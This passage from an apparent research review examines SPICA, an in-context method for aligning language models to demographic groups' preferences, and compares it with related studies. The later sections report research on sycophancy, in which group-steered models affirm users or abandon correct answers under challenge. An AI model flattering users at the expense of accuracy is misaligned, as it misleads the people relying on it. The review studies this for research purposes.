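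Pooled preferences may have done well because pooling gave each scenario at least eight raters instead of two per group, which would make the choice of its best and worst answers depend less on one person's opinion. If the extra data explains the result, collecting more ratings from each group might help group-specific alignment too.

No participant rated both kinds of answer, however, and judging by the averages, only 23 people rated the pooled answers on GPT-4o and 21 on Llama. Some people may simply have liked answers generated with examples more than others did. Chen and colleagues also do not break down the pooled results by group, so one of the four could have had poor results that the pooled figures don't show.

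With pooled preferences, SPICA's contrasting responses scored slightly below similarity-only retrieval on both models. The researchers expected little benefit in this setting, because the stability and contrast measures have little to detect in a population with few shared norms. They suggest this may be why earlier work on alignment to collective values did not develop such measures.

The Llama results don't fit easily with SPICA's suggestion that the model is too small to generalize from examples. With pooled preferences and similarity-only retrieval, Llama gained an average of 0.203 over its control response, the largest average gain for either model in the final test.

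### Does lower retrieval error lead to better answers?

On Llama, SPICA reduced the pooled retrieval error from 1.594 to 1.404, a larger improvement than the average for the separate groups. Yet participants rated its contrasting-response answers 0.156 points above the control, and those from similarity-only retrieval 0.203 points above. The difference is about 15 rating points over 315 answers and could easily be chance, but the ratings give no sign that the better-matched examples helped.

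There is no clear relationship between lower retrieval error and higher ratings across the separate groups either. On GPT-4o, SPICA reduced retrieval error most for religious Democrats, by 0.26, but they rated its contrasting-response answers slightly lower than those from similarity-only retrieval. The error fell least for non-religious Republicans, by 0.09, but their ratings rose by 0.16. On Llama, non-religious Democrats had the largest ratings gain over similarity-only retrieval, 0.18 points, although their retrieval error fell by only 0.01.

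Two things besides the effect of agreement among raters could weaken the connection. A model can imitate the wrong feature of a well-chosen example, such as its tone when the group cared about its caution. Retrieval error also compares preferences for five broad kinds of answer, whereas participants in the final test judged specific answers.

On this evidence, the improvement in retrieval error is not a reason to expect better answers. But the data are too limited to show that retrieval error is a poor proxy for answer quality. The researchers measured retrieval error on the tuning prompts, then changed the prompt format and collected the final ratings from different people on different queries. Differences of this size between groups of ten could also hide a real relationship between retrieval error and answer quality.

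### Limits of the setup

Chen and colleagues describe the study as a small proof of concept, with one source of prompts and only American participants. They caution that other groups might give different results and expect SPICA to help less when a group's members share fewer or weaker norms. They did not vary the number or make-up of the groups to test this.

The models' safeguards may also have limited what the examples could change. In the first version, the researchers point out that GPT-4o is available only through OpenAI's interface, where separate models may screen prompts and answers. If a safeguard blocks the kind of answer a group prefers, changing the examples will not produce that answer, which could make all the methods look more alike than they otherwise would.

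The ratings measure only how appropriate people found an answer, so a higher rating from a group does not mean the answer was more accurate. Chen and colleagues note that SPICA does not address other qualities, such as factual accuracy.

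## What other studies show about steering models toward groups

No study appears to have rerun SPICA or used it as a baseline. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an earlier pluralistic method but does not include it among the nine methods it compares with its own. However, research on related methods bears on several of SPICA's assumptions.

### Faithfulness to a group

Wu and Bodhwani count SPICA among the nine works in their survey that steer models toward subgroups. They warn that steering can change a model's answers without making them more faithful to the group, for example by exaggerating a stereotype. Their test measures the distance between the model's answers and the group's, before and after steering:

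gain = D(unsteered model, group) − D(steered model, group)

Here D is any measure of how much two sets of answer frequencies differ. A positive gain means steering brought the model closer to the group. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy, and an unsteered model expresses support in 50% of its answers. If steering raises the model's support to 90%, its answers have changed a lot, but they have gone from 20 points too low to 20 points too high, so the gain is zero.

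The figures for the group must come from people, independently of the steering. Wu and Bodhwani also expect a faithful method to keep working when someone rewords the instruction and to leave answers largely unchanged on questions where groups hardly differ.

SPICA's final test meets part of this standard, because new members of each group rated both the aligned and the default answers. But people can approve of an answer that does not reflect their group's views, and no one rated answers aligned to a different group. Higher ratings could therefore mean that the examples improved the answers for everyone.

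In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made this missing comparison for other steering methods. They steered four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters toward 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, and tested them on survey questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Before steering, the models chose a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. With a one-line note in the prompt that the user belonged to a group, they chose that group's most common answer 30.2% of the time and another group's 28.2% of the time.

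Training on data from group members had a much larger effect than a label alone, which did little to steer the models toward the right group. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and took the preferences from real survey respondents. The trained models chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0%. SPICA also relies on data from group members, but it puts only a few examples in the prompt, whereas each DPO model trained on at least 13,500 pairs.

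In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested whether models can work out a group's preferences from a prompt. They built 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities. GPT-4o summarized each community's 50 most upvoted posts into a profile of its values, and it used the top 20 comments in a thread to describe how members talk. Given this profile and a post, a model had to choose the comment the community liked best, predict how the community's votes were divided, or write a suitable reply. In a fourth task, the model saw the votes and had to identify the community.

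The 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025, did poorly at predicting preferences. The items offered four comments on average, so random guessing would be correct about 25% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the community's favourite 40.3% of the time, GPT-4o 38.6%, and the weakest model 29.6%. GPT-4o identified the right community in 84.3% of cases. The two tasks offer different choices, so these scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can recognize a group without being able to predict its preferences. The votes are also an imperfect record of preferences. Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the totals.

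One of their results supports SPICA's use of concrete cases. Models predicted preferences better from a summary of a community than from its basic description, and better still from its raw conversations. The models were less accurate for small communities. If models start with less information about small groups, ratings from members may be most useful for those groups.

### Examples without human labels

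SPICA's ratings cost roughly $3,300, with only two raters per group for each prompt. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested whether a model could supply the labels itself. The method assumes that a group's position on one issue helps predict its position on another. An untuned model starts with random guesses about how a group would answer a set of questions. A search program then changes the guesses one by one, mostly keeping changes that make each answer easier to predict from the rest. The finished set serves as in-context examples for the instruction-tuned version of the model.

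The researchers compared these inferred labels with human ones on the same questions, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Task | Inferred labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the most common survey answer in each of 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Predict the most common survey answer among Democrats, Republicans or independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Choose the reply preferred by people with one of four conversational styles | 78.7% | 79.2% |
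| Write an answer that represents a political group, scored from 0 to 5 by an AI judge | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Without examples, the model scored 63.9% on the first task and 69.5% on the second.

Some groups benefited more than others. On the writing task, scores rose from 2.80 to 3.88 for Republicans, from 3.82 to 4.18 for independents, and from 4.75 to 4.80 for Democrats, who had little room to improve. With GPT-4o, SPICA's gains over similarity-only retrieval were also largest for Republicans. In the survey of countries, accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

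When Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels for Nigeria on the questions where the model was least certain, accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. With labels on randomly chosen questions instead, it reached only 42%. Collecting ratings for SPICA might likewise cost less if people were paid to rate only what a model cannot predict.

However, inferred labels could not simply replace SPICA's ratings, because SPICA needs individual ratings to measure agreement, and both the inferred and the human labels in this study give one answer for a whole group. The method also requires a named group that the model already has some information about. Most of the tests had the model predict an opinion or a choice, and no group members rated the answers it wrote.

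The study also suggests that examples work better when their labels are consistent with one another, which SPICA does not consider. When Mahbub and colleagues made some of the inferred labels less consistent but kept the same share of them correct, performance fell on all four tasks. They report a loss of roughly eight points on both surveys, although their detailed results for the survey of countries imply a loss of 4.7. SPICA scores each scenario separately, and different people rated different scenarios. The examples in a prompt may therefore reflect the views of people who would disagree with one another, even if the raters of each example agreed.

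### Demographic groups or individual values

Chen and colleagues do not recommend their own four groups for practical use. Wu and Bodhwani similarly caution against assuming that people who share a demographic label share a viewpoint, though they consider such labels useful for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it. Narrower groups may fit their members better, but each has fewer people to supply data.

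*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared demographics with other ways of describing a person, using six collections of ratings and opinions on subjects such as politics, hate speech and moral dilemmas. A language model read some of each person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values that might explain them. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from this profile, from demographic information, or from the ratings the first model had read. They tested it on people whose ratings it had not seen in training.

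The earlier ratings were the most informative. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the ratings' useful information in the four larger collections. Demographic information generally added little, even when the model received all of it at once. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were highly predictive.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups with similar value profiles. Sorting people into four such groups predicted their political opinions better than self-described ideology did. Four groups also predicted judgments of hate speech better than religiosity, the best demographic grouping for that task. In the political survey, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the sorting used no demographic information. For judgments of toxic chatbot conversations, the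 groups were demographically mixed and differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language.

These results support SPICA's use of ratings rather than a description of the group, but they weaken the case for the groups it uses. Grouping people by political party is probably reasonable for political queries but less so for others. The comparison is inexact because Sorensen and colleagues predicted a person's ratings from that person's earlier ratings, whereas SPICA uses ratings from other members of the group. One of their collections came from PRISM, the source of SPICA's prompts, but that collection was too small for firm conclusions.

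SPICA could adopt this kind of grouping because it stores individual ratings. The sorting method works even when people have rated different items, which suits a scenario bank where each rater saw only 15 prompts. It raises a privacy concern because it infers values that people may not want to reveal. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles.

### Several values in one prompt

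Jiang and colleagues criticize in-context alignment for an "instruction bottleneck", meaning that when a prompt asks a model to respect several values, the answer may satisfy some and ignore others. In one of their tests, answers tended to reflect the requested values less well as the number of values rose from two to eight.

PICACO addresses this problem by searching for a better general instruction, without retraining the model. It generates answers with the current instruction, keeps the best ones, and then looks for a new instruction that would make such answers more likely. The search uses 50 prompts and up to ten rounds. In simplified form, it scores each answer as follows:

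score = β · Σ log q(value | answer) − log q(sample text | answer)

In the first term, GPT-4o mini estimates how well the answer reflects each value. The term adds the logarithms of these estimates, which favours answers that reflect every value. For example, an answer with estimates of 0.5 for two values scores better than one with 0.9 and 0.1, although both pairs have the same average. The second term penalizes answers that copy the sample text used to illustrate the values, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

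Jiang and colleagues tested PICACO on five sets of four or eight values, with GPT-4o rating the answers from 1 to 5. One set represented Confucianism through benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, PICACO scored 3.79 for that set, compared with 3.71 for the next-best method and 3.41 with no instruction. In the main comparison, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, PICACO ranked first or tied for first in five of ten cases and second in the other five.

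On Llama, URIAL's general instruction and handwritten examples did better than PICACO for both Confucianism and modern liberalism. A prompt with fixed examples can therefore handle several values about as well as an optimized instruction, at least on a small model. This matters for SPICA because Llama 3 8B gained so little from SPICA's examples.

PICACO balances several values within one answer, whereas SPICA gives separate groups different answers. The two tasks overlap when a group holds competing values, or when SPICA pools everyone's preferences. In SPICA's pooled format experiment, instructions also worked better than example responses on GPT-4o. But Jiang and colleagues found that some high-scoring answers named the requested values without properly addressing the question, so they adjusted the scores for relevance. This problem is less likely to affect SPICA's human ratings, since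 participants did not judge answers against a list of values.

### Side effects of serving separate groups

Chen and colleagues worry that aligning models to separate groups could reinforce echo chambers and fragment society, so they argue that we also need collective alignment, which seeks values acceptable to the whole population. Their results suggest that users might lose little from this, since answers based on pooled preferences were rated about as highly as group-specific ones. Wu and Bodhwani likewise distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. For instance, a tool for public debate might deliberately give more space to neglected arguments.

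Zhao and colleagues measured a different side effect, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They suspected that training a model on a group's preferred opinions would teach it to please. Besides the persona note and DPO, they tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model only on the preferred answers. They used each of the three methods to steer four models toward 13 groups, then compared each of the 156 steered versions with its original model.

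To test social sycophancy, the researchers used posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An AI judge rated how strongly each of the model's replies affirmed the poster, how fully it accepted the poster's account, and how much it hedged. To test factual sycophancy, the researchers asked the model roughly 1,000 questions with and without a hint of the user's belief. They also challenged its answers to another 1,000 questions by asking whether it was sure.

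DPO improved the opinion match for every group, but Democrats gained 6.1 percentage points more than Republicans, and women gained 6.3 points more than men. Republicans gained more than Democrats with SPICA on GPT-4o and in Mahbub and colleagues' writing task, but given the DPO result, we can't assume that steering always helps Republicans most.

Changes in sycophancy also depended on the group. Models aligned to Democrats affirmed posters more than the original models did, and those aligned to Republicans affirmed them less. The two groups of models differed by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The models aligned to Democrats also became less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged, but those aligned to Republicans did not. Averaging all seven measures hid much of these changes because increases on some cancelled decreases on others.

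Zhao and colleagues caution that greater affirmation is not necessarily flattery, since a model that has learned a group's views on family obligations may judge a family dispute differently. They also trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could come from chance in training.

None of their methods retrieved rated examples, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about SPICA. The persona note is the closest comparison because it also works through the prompt. It changed the models' sycophancy but barely improved their match with the group's opinions. SPICA's examples show a model the answers that a group most approves of, and this could also encourage the model to please users. Zhao and colleagues' factual questions could test whether SPICA's examples make a model more willing to give up a correct answer.
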